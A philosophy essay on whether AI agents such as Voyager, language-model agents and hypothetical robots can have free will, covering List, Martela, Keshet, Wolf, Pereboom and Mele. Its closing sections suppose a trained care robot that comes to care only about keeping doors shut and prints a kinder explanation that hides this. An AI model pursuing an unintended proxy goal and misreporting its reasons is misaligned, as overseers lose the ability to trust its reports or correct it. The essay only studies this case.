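List uses Dennett's idea of the intentional stance to decide whether a system is an agent at all. We take this stance towards something when we explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. We routinely do this with people, and we also do it with the program when we say it wants iron. For Dennett, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system.

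Many people dislike this definition because it seems to make agency depend on the observer. List treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. Similarly, a driving licence is good evidence that its owner can drive, but it is not the ability to drive. List compares agency to gravity, which we believe is real, and not just a useful way of talking, because it explains so much.

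This change means we can be wrong about whether a system has goals. If agency were just predictability from the intentional stance, any system we predicted well by ascribing goals to it would have those goals. On List's version it might not, just as someone may hold a driving licence and be unable to drive.

### Agents built on language models

The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela claims that some current AI systems have free will, a claim List does not make. According to the abstract of Martela's 2025 paper, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, some agents that combine a language model with memory and with software for planning and acting meet all three of List's conditions. Martela argues that the only viable explanation of what these agents do is that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions.

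Martela discusses two systems, one of which is Voyager, a real program that plays Minecraft. A survey, *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), gives its long-term goal as "discovering as many diverse things as possible". This open goal leaves the program much to work out. *Voyager* (2023), the paper that introduced the program, describes a loop in which the language model receives feedback from the game, reports of errors in its attempts, and a check on whether it completed its task. Martela uses Voyager as an example of a machine that forms smaller goals, makes plans to achieve them and changes the plans when they fail.

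The other system is Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone that Martela gives the cognitive abilities of today's uncrewed aircraft. This example moves the argument from a game to decisions about killing people, where it matters much more whether a machine makes its own choices. Because Spitenik is fictional, it can show what we should say about a drone that worked as Martela describes, but it isn't evidence of how real drones work.

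Martela's claim that no other explanation is viable seems too strong. If Voyager kept repeating a plan that had already failed, the wording of its instructions or a known weakness of its language model might explain this better than anything it wanted. The intentional stance probably gives the best explanation of Voyager's successes but a weaker one of its mistakes. The same is true of people to some extent, so this does not refute Martela. But it suggests that we should look at particular decisions before we say that a system controls what it does.

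Before Voyager, Park and colleagues made a simulated town, Smallville, in which a language model controls each character, starting from a paragraph about the character's job and relationships. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) quotes Park and colleagues as comparing the characters to "animated Disney characters" and denying that they have genuine agency. The comparison points to a real danger of seeing agency where there is none. We can often predict what a cartoon duck will do from what it seems to want, although it wants nothing and an animator drew every frame. But the duck fails List's third condition, because it has no goal that we could change to get different behaviour. A character in Smallville may pass, since nobody decided its next step in advance, and a different opening paragraph may lead it to act differently.

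Martela claims only that these agents have "functional" free will. He does not claim that they are conscious, or that they have what he calls physical free will, in which intentions alter physical chains of causes. List agrees with much of this but rejects the distinction between functional and physical free will, because it may suggest that the functional kind is lesser. He thinks free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind.

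### The dispute over the chess program

McCarthy attributed a simple kind of free will to a chess program because it works out where each move would lead and plays the one it prefers. List admits that this description fits, but says we can also describe a chess computer as a rule that takes it from each position to the next, with no mention of goals or choices. The second description seems to explain the moves equally well, so List thinks calling the machine free would over-interpret it. He says the same about a thermostat, which we could describe as "believing" that the room is too cold. He says we should attribute free will only when it is clearly better to view the system as an agent than not to.

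In a footnote, List raises a difficulty for this answer. If we have to mention the program's scoring formula to state the rule, we may not have got rid of the idea of choosing. The difficulty seems serious. A thermostat's rule fits in one line: turn the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it. A chess program's rule covers more than 10⁴⁰ positions, so nobody could write it out position by position. In practice we would have to say that the program moves to the position with the best score, which is close to the description we were trying to replace.

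List could reply that the program's code describes the whole search as arithmetic, without mentioning goals. This is true, but someone could also describe Voyager's language model as arithmetic, although the description would be far longer and harder to follow. List says that a system may qualify if it is so complex that explanations without agency are "practically infeasible", which makes it sound as if free will depends on who is doing the explaining. McCarthy's Martians, who can follow a computer's electronics, might find such explanations feasible for a chess program, for Voyager and for us. Human abilities also change. Anthropic's researchers need hours to trace what a language model does with a few dozen words. If a new tool reduced this to a second, it would be odd to conclude that the model had become less free.

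One way out is to say that needing the intentional stance to explain a system is only evidence that the system is an agent. Voyager could then be an agent even if the Martians can explain it without the stance. But this answer also weakens the case against the chess program, which might be an agent even if we can explain it without treating it as one.

A better answer uses the two counterfactuals, whose truth does not depend on who is watching. A Martian who followed every electrical charge could predict that the Minecraft program would dig. To know that it would also have dug in the rain, but not if its goal had been to get food, the Martian would have to consider many other patterns of charge. It would find that these patterns fall into groups according to the program's goal. So we did not invent the goal to make up for our limited grasp of the physics.

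But the chess program also passes this test. If we increase the weight it gives to a sheltered king, it castles in positions where it previously didn't, and it still does so when we change unimportant details. Even the thermostat passes if we treat its temperature setting as its goal. It's hard to see how List's test could clearly exclude the chess program without depending on the observer.

Perhaps he doesn't need both. List also says that agency can be rich or narrow, and that judgments of free will may therefore come in degrees. On that view, a chess program has very narrow agency because it pursues one goal in one small world, while Voyager has broader agency and people have much broader agency still. List and McCarthy would then disagree mainly about how much agency a thing needs before we say it has free will.

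### Keshet's case against language models

Keshet objects to something more basic. He thinks that nothing inside a language model is really a belief or a goal, even if we can predict the model well by talking as if there were. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. To commit itself, an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard its actions as its own.
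3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for moral responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own, so they lack this free will.
5. So language models are not morally responsible for anything.

In philosophy, "intentionality" means being about something, and has no special connection with doing things on purpose. Keshet gives the example of someone who sees a dog and thinks "There is a dog in the yard". The thought is about the dog and means something to the person who has it, so its intentionality is intrinsic. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people use thermometers to measure it, so its intentionality is derived. The person has made a mistake if there is no dog, whereas Keshet says a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is just malfunctioning.

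The first two premises rest on what we expect of responsible people. Someone who deliberately deceives another person has adopted a course of action and can be asked to answer for it, unlike someone who knocks another person over during an epileptic seizure. A person who makes a promise understands what would count as keeping it and can later admit breaking it. Keshet thinks this is possible only for an agent whose intentions mean something to the agent itself.

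The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which Keshet supports with two older arguments. In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols with other symbols. People outside pass in questions and get back answers that look sensible to them, but the person in the room understands nothing. Searle concluded that following rules for handling symbols is not enough for understanding. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could get their meaning from nothing but other symbols, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He compared it to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese.

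Keshet applies both arguments to language models. They learn which pieces of text tend to follow which others, and he thinks this process gives the text no meaning for the model. Some newer models also take in images or sound, but Keshet replies that they often rely too much on text and describe things that are not there, so their connection with the world is still weak. He also objects to models that write out several lines of reasoning and pick the most common conclusion, because counting conclusions is not the same as judging which one has the best reasons behind it.

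Part of this description is out of date. Keshet writes that models learn by predicting the next token of existing text, and that sampling plays no part in training. Training begins that way, but developers now commonly add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts at a task and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. When the task is to repair a program or complete a job in a simulated world, the results of the model's output change the model. This does not show that the model understands anything, but Keshet can't support the fourth premise by claiming that language models learn only from other people's text.

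In an appendix, Keshet considers an objection based on the intentional stance. He replies that the stance helps us to predict a system but does not show that the system's beliefs mean anything to it. This is a fair point against Dennett's definition, but it has less force against List, who agrees that prediction is only evidence. To answer List, Keshet would have to show that another explanation fits the evidence better. "Statistical patterns" is too general to explain why a program digs when it wants iron but not when it wants food.

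Functionalists raise a different objection, that what makes something a belief or a pain is the role it plays in a system: what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. A machine whose states had the right roles would have beliefs, whatever it was made of. Keshet answers that two systems may match in their inputs and outputs even though the states of one mean nothing to it. But functionalists care about how a system is organised inside, and a system with the right outputs could have the wrong organisation. To meet their objection, Keshet would need to say what intrinsic intentionality adds once all the internal roles are in place. Searle had views about this, but a functionalist won't accept them without further argument.

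Compatibilists object that free will requires only the right kind of causes, such as ones that respond to reasons. Keshet largely agrees, but says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern what language models do. He may not have to choose between the two, since nerve cells govern what people do and people still respond to reasons. If a model does respond to reasons, its training statistics may be why. We could test whether it does by changing the reasons and seeing whether its decisions change in the right way.

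Keshet's best evidence is in his reply to the objection that language models produce sophisticated moral arguments. He points out that a model may write that people ought to keep their promises, and later write a justification for breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. People are inconsistent too, but we can usually hold them to a promise they made days earlier, which we can't do with a language model that keeps no memory between conversations. Keshet's argument is weaker against an agent with a lasting memory, which could record a promise, check its plans against it and reject any plan that would break it. Keshet would say that the record means nothing to the agent, but the agent would still be doing much of what we want from someone who has made a commitment.

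### Does a free agent have to be conscious?

Consciousness may be what Keshet finds missing. Here, a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. List denies that free will requires consciousness. An observer can in principle check all three of his conditions from the outside, whereas consciousness is a matter of how things are for the subject. He thinks something could choose and control its actions without feeling anything, or have experiences without controlling anything. He accepts that agency and consciousness may always occur together in animals, but he prefers to keep his definition minimal and leave it to further argument whether agency needs consciousness.

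One can agree with List about this without being a compatibilist or thinking that minds are purely physical. In *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, Søvik (2022) assumes that human consciousness is not physical, that robots lack it and that free will requires indeterminism, but he still argues that a robot could have a large degree of free will. On his account, people start life without free will. They remember the results of their choices as good or bad, these memories influence later choices, and over the years they build a self that helps cause what they do. A robot could develop in a similar way, though if it had no feelings, something else, such as a score, would presumably have to mark results as good or bad.

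*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List by two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, treats his conditions as necessary but not sufficient. It distinguishes three levels:

| Level | What it requires | Which systems reach it, according to the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Functional autonomy | Flexible pursuit of fixed goals without a person intervening at each step | Self-driving cars; language models on routine tasks |
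| Strong free will | Also the ability to revise ultimate goals in the light of values, which is said to need consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride | No current AI system |
| Moral responsibility | Also sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on reasons | No current AI system |

The critique argues that List describes the first level and calls it free will. This seems partly right, since his three conditions don't require an agent to be able to question its ultimate goals. (The critique also objects that developers chose those goals, which is a separate problem.) But the second level combines the ability to revise one's goals with the ability to feel, and an agent might have one without the other. The critique connects them by arguing that nobody can care about values without feeling anything. If a machine without feelings sensibly revised its ultimate goals, it would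 be unclear whether it had reached the second level.

The critique also misdescribes List in two places. It presents him as treating beliefs and goals as convenient summaries with no causal power, but his third condition requires them to make the difference to an action. It also says he equates free will with "access consciousness", which means having information available for reasoning and report. List says consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will, and he does not replace it with access consciousness.

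The critique cites experiments by Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, as evidence that feelings matter. These followed a study in which the philosopher Joshua Shepherd asked people about a robot called Sal that finds a wallet. Some read that Sal steals it and others that Sal returns it. In both cases, people tended to judge that Sal acted freely if they had read that it was conscious, and to deny this if they had read that it was not.

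Nahmias and colleagues wanted to know which part of consciousness produces this effect. In their first study, they analysed answers from 324 students at Georgia State University. One group read about robots that look and act just like people and can learn from experience, another about robots whose makers had programmed in everything they would need, and a third about humans. All three groups read about the same behaviour, such as freeing a dog's paw from a grate or hesitating between two breakfast cereals. They then rated statements about free will, responsibility, emotions and other capacities from 1 to 7.

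The students attributed much less free will to the robots than to the humans, although both behaved in the same way. They rated the robots near the middle of the scale, so they seem to have been unsure about them. Whether the robots learned or were fully programmed made no detectable difference, which is surprising if people think that programming takes away a machine's freedom. Students who said that the robots had conscious experiences also attributed more free will to them. But those students were not randomly assigned to that group, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

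The second study avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to two groups. One group was told that the robots really feel pain, see colours and have emotions, and the other that they only appear to. The researchers analysed 278 answers. The table gives the *F* statistic for each kind of rating, which is larger when the difference between the groups is large compared with the variation within them.

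| What the students rated | *F* | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious sensation | 22.03 | Yes |
| Basic emotions, such as fear and happiness | 13.73 | Yes |
| Emotions such as guilt, pride and regret | 6.89 | Yes |
| Free will | 3.89 | Just (*p* = .05) |
| Understanding other minds | 2.36 | No |
| Moral responsibility | 0.80 | No |
| Reasoning and reflection | 0.55 | No |

Guilt, pride and regret have their own row because the British philosopher Peter Strawson had argued that holding people responsible is closely tied to emotions like these. The researchers then asked whether beliefs about emotion could explain the effect of consciousness on free will. The estimated effect fell from 0.31 to 0.003 once they took the emotion ratings into account. Ratings of guilt, pride and similar emotions predicted free will best, while ratings of sensation did not predict it. Nahmias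 and colleagues suggest that this is because a free agent is one to whom its choices can matter, and nothing can matter to something that cannot feel joy or disappointment.

The evidence for this idea is modest. The effect on free will was small, and the students rated emotion and free will in the same survey, so it's hard to tell which rating influenced the other. The description of the conscious robots also mentioned emotions explicitly. Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, found that describing an agent's behaviour as determined, or not, can change whether people think the agent is conscious. So judgments about agency may affect judgments about consciousness, as well as the other way round.

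The results also don't support everything the Sharif critique takes from them. It claims that a system that cannot feel guilt or pride cannot be meaningfully responsible, but in the second study, telling people that the robots were conscious did not significantly change how responsible they thought the robots were. In any case, these experiments show how people use the words "free will", and people could be wrong about what free will needs. Nahmias and colleagues do not treat ordinary opinion as decisive, but they reasonably ask anyone who rejects it to explain why so many people are mistaken.

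### Free will without responsibility

List can accept much of what his critics say about responsibility because he thinks it requires more than free will. He uses "free will" to describe and explain behaviour, and treats "responsible" as a moral term. A chimpanzee probably has goals, options and control over what it does, but we don't hold it morally responsible. To be responsible, an agent must also be capable of moral thought. List could therefore agree with Keshet that language models are not responsible for anything, and still reject Keshet's claim that the free will worth discussing is the kind that responsibility requires.

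Many philosophers care about free will mainly because of its connection with responsibility, as Dennett did and Keshet does. If List tells them that a machine has free will but that nobody could fairly blame it, they may feel that he has changed the subject. But separating free will from responsibility is useful in practice. It lets us ask whether a drone selected its target because of its own goals, which is a question about how the drone works, before we decide who should be held responsible for the death.

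The Sharif critique warns that companies will use the language of free will to escape blame, by claiming that "the system decided, not us". The danger is real, and an announcement from Martela's university, carried by Neuroscience News, illustrates it by suggesting that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent. But in an interview in ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, Martela says that the developer of a drone "still carries the main responsibility". He compares the drone to a dog that attacks a child. We blame the dog and try to train it, but the owner should have trained it earlier or kept it away from children. He also says in Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* that developers who instruct an AI system how to behave pass on their own moral convictions.

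The dog example shows that a company's excuse would fail even if its machine did decide. List compares AI systems with corporations, which he also regards as agents that make choices. When a company decides to sell a product it knows is dangerous, we can hold the company responsible and still blame the directors who voted to sell it.

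## Does it matter that someone else chose what the machine wants?

None of List's three conditions concerns where an agent's goals come from. Voyager works out many smaller goals for itself, but its makers chose the overall one. People did not choose their first desires either. Anyone who suspects that a machine's choices are really those of the person who chose its goals has to explain why the same suspicion does not extend to people, or accept that it does.

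### A robot whose thoughts come from its programmer

Susan Wolf (1981), in *The Importance of Free Will*, imagines a robot that looks and behaves exactly like a human being. A programmer determines everything it does, chooses and thinks, moment by moment if necessary. In a passage quoted in *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, she compares the programmer to an author with a character, or to a magician with complete control over someone's thoughts and movements.

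Wolf concluded that a purely rational person who knew the facts about such a robot would take only the objective attitude towards it, as a mechanic does towards a car. They would not have reactive attitudes towards it, which are feelings such as gratitude and resentment that we have towards people because of what they do to us. A car that won't start may make its owner angry, but it would be absurd to punish the car.

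Her reason is that the robot makes its choices "only because he is programmed to so choose". Thoughts that sound like reasons may come before its decisions, but it does not reason its way to them as we do. Suppose the robot thinks "My neighbour is ill" and then takes her some soup. If the programmer sent the thought and the movements separately, the thought did not produce the movements. The programmer could have replaced it with a thought about football, and the neighbour would still have got her soup. The neighbour's illness was therefore not the robot's reason for taking the soup, though it may have been the programmer's.

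*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* replies that Wolf's programmer is actually an operator. To make the robot pass for human, the programmer would need to know at all times what its cameras and microphones were picking up, like someone steering an underwater vehicle from a ship. On this view, it makes sense to resent what the robot does because the operator is doing it, and anyone who shouts at the robot is shouting at the operator.

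This is a fair description of the case, but it supports Wolf's verdict on the robot itself. If a second operator took over the controls, we would not go on resenting the robot for what the first one did. The reply is more useful for showing that we can learn little from Wolf's example about a machine that runs a stored program on its own. In that machine, information about the neighbour's illness might really lead it to bring the soup.

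The same paper also claims that if an ordinary programmed robot behaved just like a person, we would have no reason to take the objective attitude towards it, since whatever makes us think we are responsible would be equally true of the robot. This seems too quick, because Wolf's operated robot also behaves just like a person. We can't tell from behaviour alone whose agency is involved, so we would also need to know how the robot produces the behaviour.

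*Engineering responsibility* (2022) considers the view that our practices of holding one another responsible partly determine who is responsible. If that is right, engineers might create a responsible agent by designing a machine that fits properly into those practices.

### Original and derived agency

The most direct argument that design rules out agency starts with a paranoid survivalist called Ted, who rigs a gun with strings and pulleys to fire when anyone opens his door. If it kills the postman, we blame Ted, not the contraption. Later Ted builds a robot, R2D3, that scans faces and shoots anybody it doesn't recognise. It adds a face to its list of friends whenever Ted opens the door and talks to someone in a normal tone, so the postman is safe. When the postman falls ill, R2D3 shoots his substitute.

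It would make no more sense to put R2D3 in a secure hospital than to put the strings and pulleys there. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* explains this by saying that R2D3's agency is derived from Ted's, much as a thermometer reading gets its meaning from the people who use it. The general argument is:

1. An agent must have original agency.
2. Anything that someone designed and programmed has only derived agency.
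3. Nothing with only derived agency has original agency.
4. Every machine needs someone or something to design and program it.
5. So no machine can be an agent.

Today's language models challenge the argument because nobody programmed their behaviour line by line. The paper already includes a reply to this objection. On its account, a system that learns by reward and punishment owes its agency to whoever gives the rewards, and one that evolves inside a computer owes it to whoever directs the evolution. A machine designed by another machine has agency derived at two removes. The designer also deserves the credit when a machine does something the designer didn't expect.

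But parents also reward and punish their children, and we don't conclude that the children's actions belong to the parents. "Derived" seems to cover two relations here. Someone's agency may derive from another person's because that person caused them to have their aims, or because they are only carrying out that person's plan. R2D3 has derived agency in both senses, since Ted wanted it to shoot strangers. But a trained machine might do something its trainers were trying hard to prevent. The trainers caused it to have its aims, but it is not carrying out their plan.

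The argument also implies that origin alone can determine whether a machine is an agent, which is hard to believe. Suppose a freak storm assembled a robot exactly like one that a company had built. The storm had no aims from which the robot's agency could derive, so the argument gives us no reason to deny that this robot is an agent. Yet by the same argument the company's robot can't be one, although the two would think and do the same things in the same circumstances.

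A sceptic could instead look for some ability that designed things always lack. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) examines an argument of this sort, made in 1981 by the American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker. She argued that computers can't act because acting requires intentions, and intending to do something requires thinking of oneself as "I", which rule-following can't produce. Berkich replies that this requirement is too strict even for people. He gives the example of a caveman fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger, who would waste precious seconds if he first had to think "I shall climb this tree". Baker later accepted that infants and dogs have a minimal kind of agency without any concept of themselves, and denied that being an artefact is a deficiency in itself.

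### Designed people

Some incompatibilists use designed agents to argue that no determined person is free. They describe someone who meets all the usual compatibilist conditions for acting freely, such as being responsive to reasons and, as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed, acting on a desire that one wants to act on. They then add that somebody else arranged for this person to meet those conditions and to perform a particular act.

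In the best-known version, by Derk Pereboom, a man called Professor Plum kills someone called White for selfish reasons. There are four stories about how this came about:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum thinks about what to do. This makes his reasoning more selfish, and they know that he will therefore decide to kill White.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life, in a way that leads to the same decision years later.
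3. Plum's community trained him so rigorously in childhood that he came to reason in this selfish way.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a determined world.

Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button, in the sense that he does not deserve blame just for knowingly doing wrong. There seems to be no relevant difference between pressing a button now and programming Plum long ago, between early programming and rigorous training, or between rigorous training and an ordinary upbringing. If we treat like cases alike, Plum is not responsible in any of them. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for this is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision each time.

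In an earlier version of the button story, the neuroscientists produced Plum's every thought and decision, as Wolf's programmer does. Critics objected that Plum would then hardly be an agent at all. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) develops this objection and uses it to distinguish the manipulated Plum from people determined by ordinary causes. If the objection is right, the neuroscientists undermine Plum's agency as well as his freedom, and we can't infer anything about ordinary people from his case.

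In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom has the neuroscientists intervene only once to get Plum to kill White. He compares their effect on Plum to that of a bad smell, which can make people judge others more harshly without turning them into puppets. He imagines that selfishness can be measured in units, and that the neuroscientists work out that 15 units will be just enough. They produce exactly 15 because extra units are expensive. If Plum had just heard about an unexpectedly large pay rise, it would have taken 16 units, so with only 15 he would have let White live. Plum therefore responds to his circumstances, and no irresistible urge makes him kill.

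Nahmias pointed out that readers may still assume the neuroscientists would have turned up the dial if Plum had been about to refrain. That would make Plum's situation unlike an ordinary one. Pereboom answered by stipulating that the neuroscientists' equipment can't go above 15.

These changes make Plum a much more convincing agent, but also make it less obvious that he is blameless. We usually blame people who behave badly because their team has lost. Pereboom recognises that some readers may waver, and reminds them that the neuroscientists correctly calculated that 15 units would guarantee the decision. But a bad mood could guarantee a decision just as surely without anyone calculating its effect. An incompatibilist will say that the bad mood also excuses the person, while a compatibilist may start to doubt that the neuroscientists' button excuses Plum.

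The American philosopher Alfred Mele removed the brain interference altogether. In his story, a goddess called Diana lives in a determined universe and knows its complete state and its laws. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. So she puts together a zygote, a fertilised egg, whose atoms are arranged so that it will grow into a man called Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up healthy and self-controlled. Thirty years later he thinks carefully, judges that a certain act is best and performs it, just as Diana planned. Mele's argument runs:

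1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for anything.
2. Where freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any normal zygote comes to exist in a determined universe.
3. So determinism rules out free action and responsibility.

Mele himself is undecided about whether Ernie is free. The argument depends on our reaction to Ernie and on our finding nothing that sets him apart from everyone else. Unlike the consequence argument, it does not depend on what "could have done otherwise" means.

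Diana is much like a programmer who can foresee everything a program will do. The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that artificial agents can't be responsible because they resemble manipulated people. But if Mele's second premise is true, and manipulation is the only thing that keeps machines from being responsible, the same argument also counts against people in a determined world. Keshet avoids this problem because his case against language models doesn't depend on their having a designer.

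### Could the designed agent be free after all?

The American philosopher Michael McKenna accepts that Plum and Ernie may be free and responsible. Frankfurt similarly thought it irrelevant whether the causes that shape us are natural forces or "the deliberate manipulative designs of other human agents". This position is often called the hard-line reply, because it requires compatibilists to accept something many people find hard to believe.

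John Martin Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, makes Ernie's responsibility easier to accept by telling his story in a different order. He begins with John and Mary, a couple whose contraception fails. Their son Ernie grows up in a determined universe and does something thirty years later. If we already think that determined people can be responsible, the failed contraception gives us no reason to think that Ernie isn't. It also wouldn't matter if his parents had wanted a child, or even hoped that he would one day do exactly what he does. We can then replace the couple with Diana, and it's hard to see why the change should take away Ernie's responsibility.

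Fischer calls the result a "Dialectical Stalemate" and does not claim that it proves compatibilism. Someone who starts with Diana may extend their doubts about Ernie to ordinary people, while someone who starts with John and Mary may extend their confidence from ordinary people to Ernie. Fischer sees no independent reason to prefer either starting point. Pereboom partly agrees. He says a compatibilist who doesn't share his reaction to the cases isn't being irrational, but he hopes the cases will influence people who haven't made up their minds.

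The stalemate is a bigger problem for defenders of machine freedom than for defenders of human freedom. In ordinary human cases, nobody designed the person, and we can start from those. Every machine we know of had designers, so a defender has to start with people and argue that the machine is like them in the ways that matter here.

Cyr (2018) argues in *Carving a Life from Legacy* that an agent can act freely from a character it did not choose. If any of us ever acts freely, there must have been a first time. We cannot have freely chosen the character we acted from that first time, since that choice would have been an earlier free act. So unless nobody is ever free, it must be possible to act freely from an unchosen character. Cyr applies this to artificial intelligence. If a machine had the psychological structure that makes people free, the fact that its makers gave it its first desires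 would not count against its freedom.

This seems to me the best reply to the claim that a machine can't be free because someone else gave it its goals. It is less convincing when Cyr extends it to Beth, a character in another of Mele's stories. Beth worked for years to become a kind person. One night, a team of psychologists replaces her values with those of Chuck, who worked just as hard to become cruel. Beth wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, reflects on this desire, approves of it and kills him. Cyr thinks Beth still acts freely, but to a lesser degree because she has less control over what she is like.

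The psychologists destroyed values that Beth had made her own, whereas a child's first character does not replace anything. That looks like a good reason to treat the two differently. A new machine is like the child in this respect. A machine that has run for years and formed its own aims is more like Beth if its developers retrain it overnight to want something else.

### Does the agent's history matter?

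Historical compatibilists think Beth's case shows that freedom depends partly on the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to sunburn. Two burns may look and feel alike, but a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. Similarly, Ann, another of Mele's characters, may have the same values as the altered Beth and do the same thing, yet be free because she acquired those values normally.

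Fischer and his colleague Mark Ravizza require that agents act from a reasons-responsive process that is their own. The process must respond to reasons in a pattern that makes sense. If a woman would stop waltzing for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001, something has gone wrong with how she decides. Agents make the process their own by taking responsibility for it. They must see that their choices affect the world and accept that others may fairly praise or blame them, and they must not have acquired these beliefs through brainwashing or trickery.

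Mele suggests a weaker condition. Agents may have got their values in any way, so long as nobody bypassed their ability to judge values and gave them ones they can't shed. Beth fails this test because the psychologists bypassed her judgement. It's less clear what the condition implies about values that engineers build into a machine at the start, because the machine did not yet have any judgement to bypass.

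These conditions deal well with Beth's case but not with Ernie's. Diana never interfered with Ernie after making the zygote. He grew up, formed his values and took responsibility for his choices much as other people do, and she foresaw all of it. Pereboom makes the same point by imagining neuroscientists who also cause the steps through which Plum comes to take responsibility. A historical compatibilist then has to say, as McKenna does, that the designed agent may be free. Fischer says this about agents whose designers act only at the beginning of the agents' lives.

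The requirement to take responsibility would exempt people who never see themselves as fair targets for blame, even though this attitude may be part of what we blame them for. A company could also exempt a machine by building it never to accept that blame was fair. Mele's condition avoids this problem because it depends on how agents got their values, not on how they see themselves.

Some compatibilists think instead that the manipulator is the problem. On this view, Ernie is unfree because Diana intended him to do what he did, and ordinary people are not in that position. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes the usual test for such views, which is to replace the manipulator with a natural force. In one example, discussed in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals that directly change him. The signals are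 sent at random by a machine that nobody designed or controls. If Plum seems as unfree as he would if neuroscientists controlled the machine, their intentions can't be what took his freedom away.

Fischer uses a similar substitution to get the opposite result. In his story, a robot with no mind and no plans for the future implants Ernie's zygote at a fertility clinic, and Ernie seems as responsible as anyone else. If Diana secretly did the robot's job, it's hard to see how Ernie's responsibility would change. The two examples suggest that it matters less whether someone arranged an influence than whether the influence bypassed the agent's own judgement.

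*Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will* describes a manipulated agent who meets the conditions that various libertarians have set for free action. If this agent seems unfree, manipulation is a problem for libertarians too.

### The power to revise one's values

We might care less about where an agent's values came from if the agent could change them. The philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji holds that a person's values are authentic only if they arose in a way that helps the person assess them and leaves the person free not to act on them. If adults beat a child until she is sweet to everyone, her sweetness is not authentic, because the beatings did nothing to help her understand other people and made it harder for her to develop.

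Suppose engineers build a care robot to keep the residents of a nursing home safe. One version can find better ways to keep them safe but can never reconsider whether their safety justifies restricting them. Another might notice that the residents are miserable when it stops them from going out, and start giving more weight to their wishes. The second robot's later aims are more its own, even though its makers gave it the ability to revise them.

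The power to revise values can make an agent freer than it was, but it does not answer Pereboom or Mele, because Ernie may have that power and Diana could still have foreseen every revision he would make. It also can't make anyone the sole author of what they want, because an agent has to rely on some values to revise others. The care robot reconsidered safety because it already cared about misery, and if it later reconsiders misery, it will do so based on something else it cares about. Cyr points out that if we demanded control over every earlier stage of our character, we would need an endless past.

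### Four machines

Suppose a care robot hides the car keys of a resident who can no longer drive safely. It might have come to do this in four ways. A technician may have sent it every thought and movement by radio. An engineer may have foreseen that evening and built the robot to reason its way to hiding the keys. Engineers may have given it the general aims of keeping residents safe and respecting their wishes, and left the rest to the robot. Or developers may have trained it on thousands of simulated evenings, without being able to predict what it would do on this one.

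The table assumes that the robots' actions are determined. It also assumes that every robot except the steered one responds to reasons and has beliefs and goals that produce its actions. Keshet would reject this second assumption for any robot that ran on a language model.

| Theory | Steered by a technician | Built for this one act | Built with general aims | Trained, with no one able to foresee the act |
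|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agency argument | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Incompatibilism | Not free | Not free | Not free | Not free |
| McKenna's hard-line reply | Not free, if its thoughts do not produce its acts | May be free | May be free | May be free |
| Fischer and Ravizza's historical view | Not free | Free if it has taken responsibility for how it decides | The same | The same |
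| Manipulator-focused views | Not free | Not free | Probably free | Probably free |
| Views that require the power to revise values | Not free | Free only if it has this power | The same | The same |

The steered robot is not free under any of the theories, though the reasons differ. The technician hid the keys, using the robot as a tool.

Compatibilists disagree most about the robot built for one act. Suppose its engineer and the engineers who chose general aims happened to build identical robots. The first engineer had calculated what the robot would do that evening, and the others hadn't. Both robots would hide the keys for the same reasons, and both would return them if a doctor said the resident was fit to drive. On a view that focuses on the manipulator, only the robot built with general aims is free. That is hard to accept, because the robots differ only in what their makers knew and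 wanted. This difference matters a great deal, though, when we ask how far to blame the engineer.

In practice, a robot built for one act would probably be much cruder. Its engineer would need it to behave sensibly only on that evening, so it might keep hiding the keys whatever the doctor said. We would then have good reason to call it less free, because it responded poorly to reasons, not because the engineer foresaw what it would do.

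Perhaps nobody chose what the trained robot wants. Suppose its developers rewarded it whenever all the residents were safely indoors at midnight. They hoped it would come to care about the residents, but it might have come to care only about keeping the doors shut. If it hid the keys for that reason, it was pursuing an aim nobody meant it to have. In that case, it did not hide them on its developers' behalf, though they may still be to blame for training it carelessly, as parents may be for how they bring up a child.

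## Can a system act for a reason it cannot state?

A care robot that hides a resident's car keys only to keep the doors shut may be unable to say so. It might print nothing, or it might print a kinder explanation that doesn't mention the doors. In either case, we can ask whether it had a reason for hiding the keys, and whether a system that can't state its reasons is less free than one that can.

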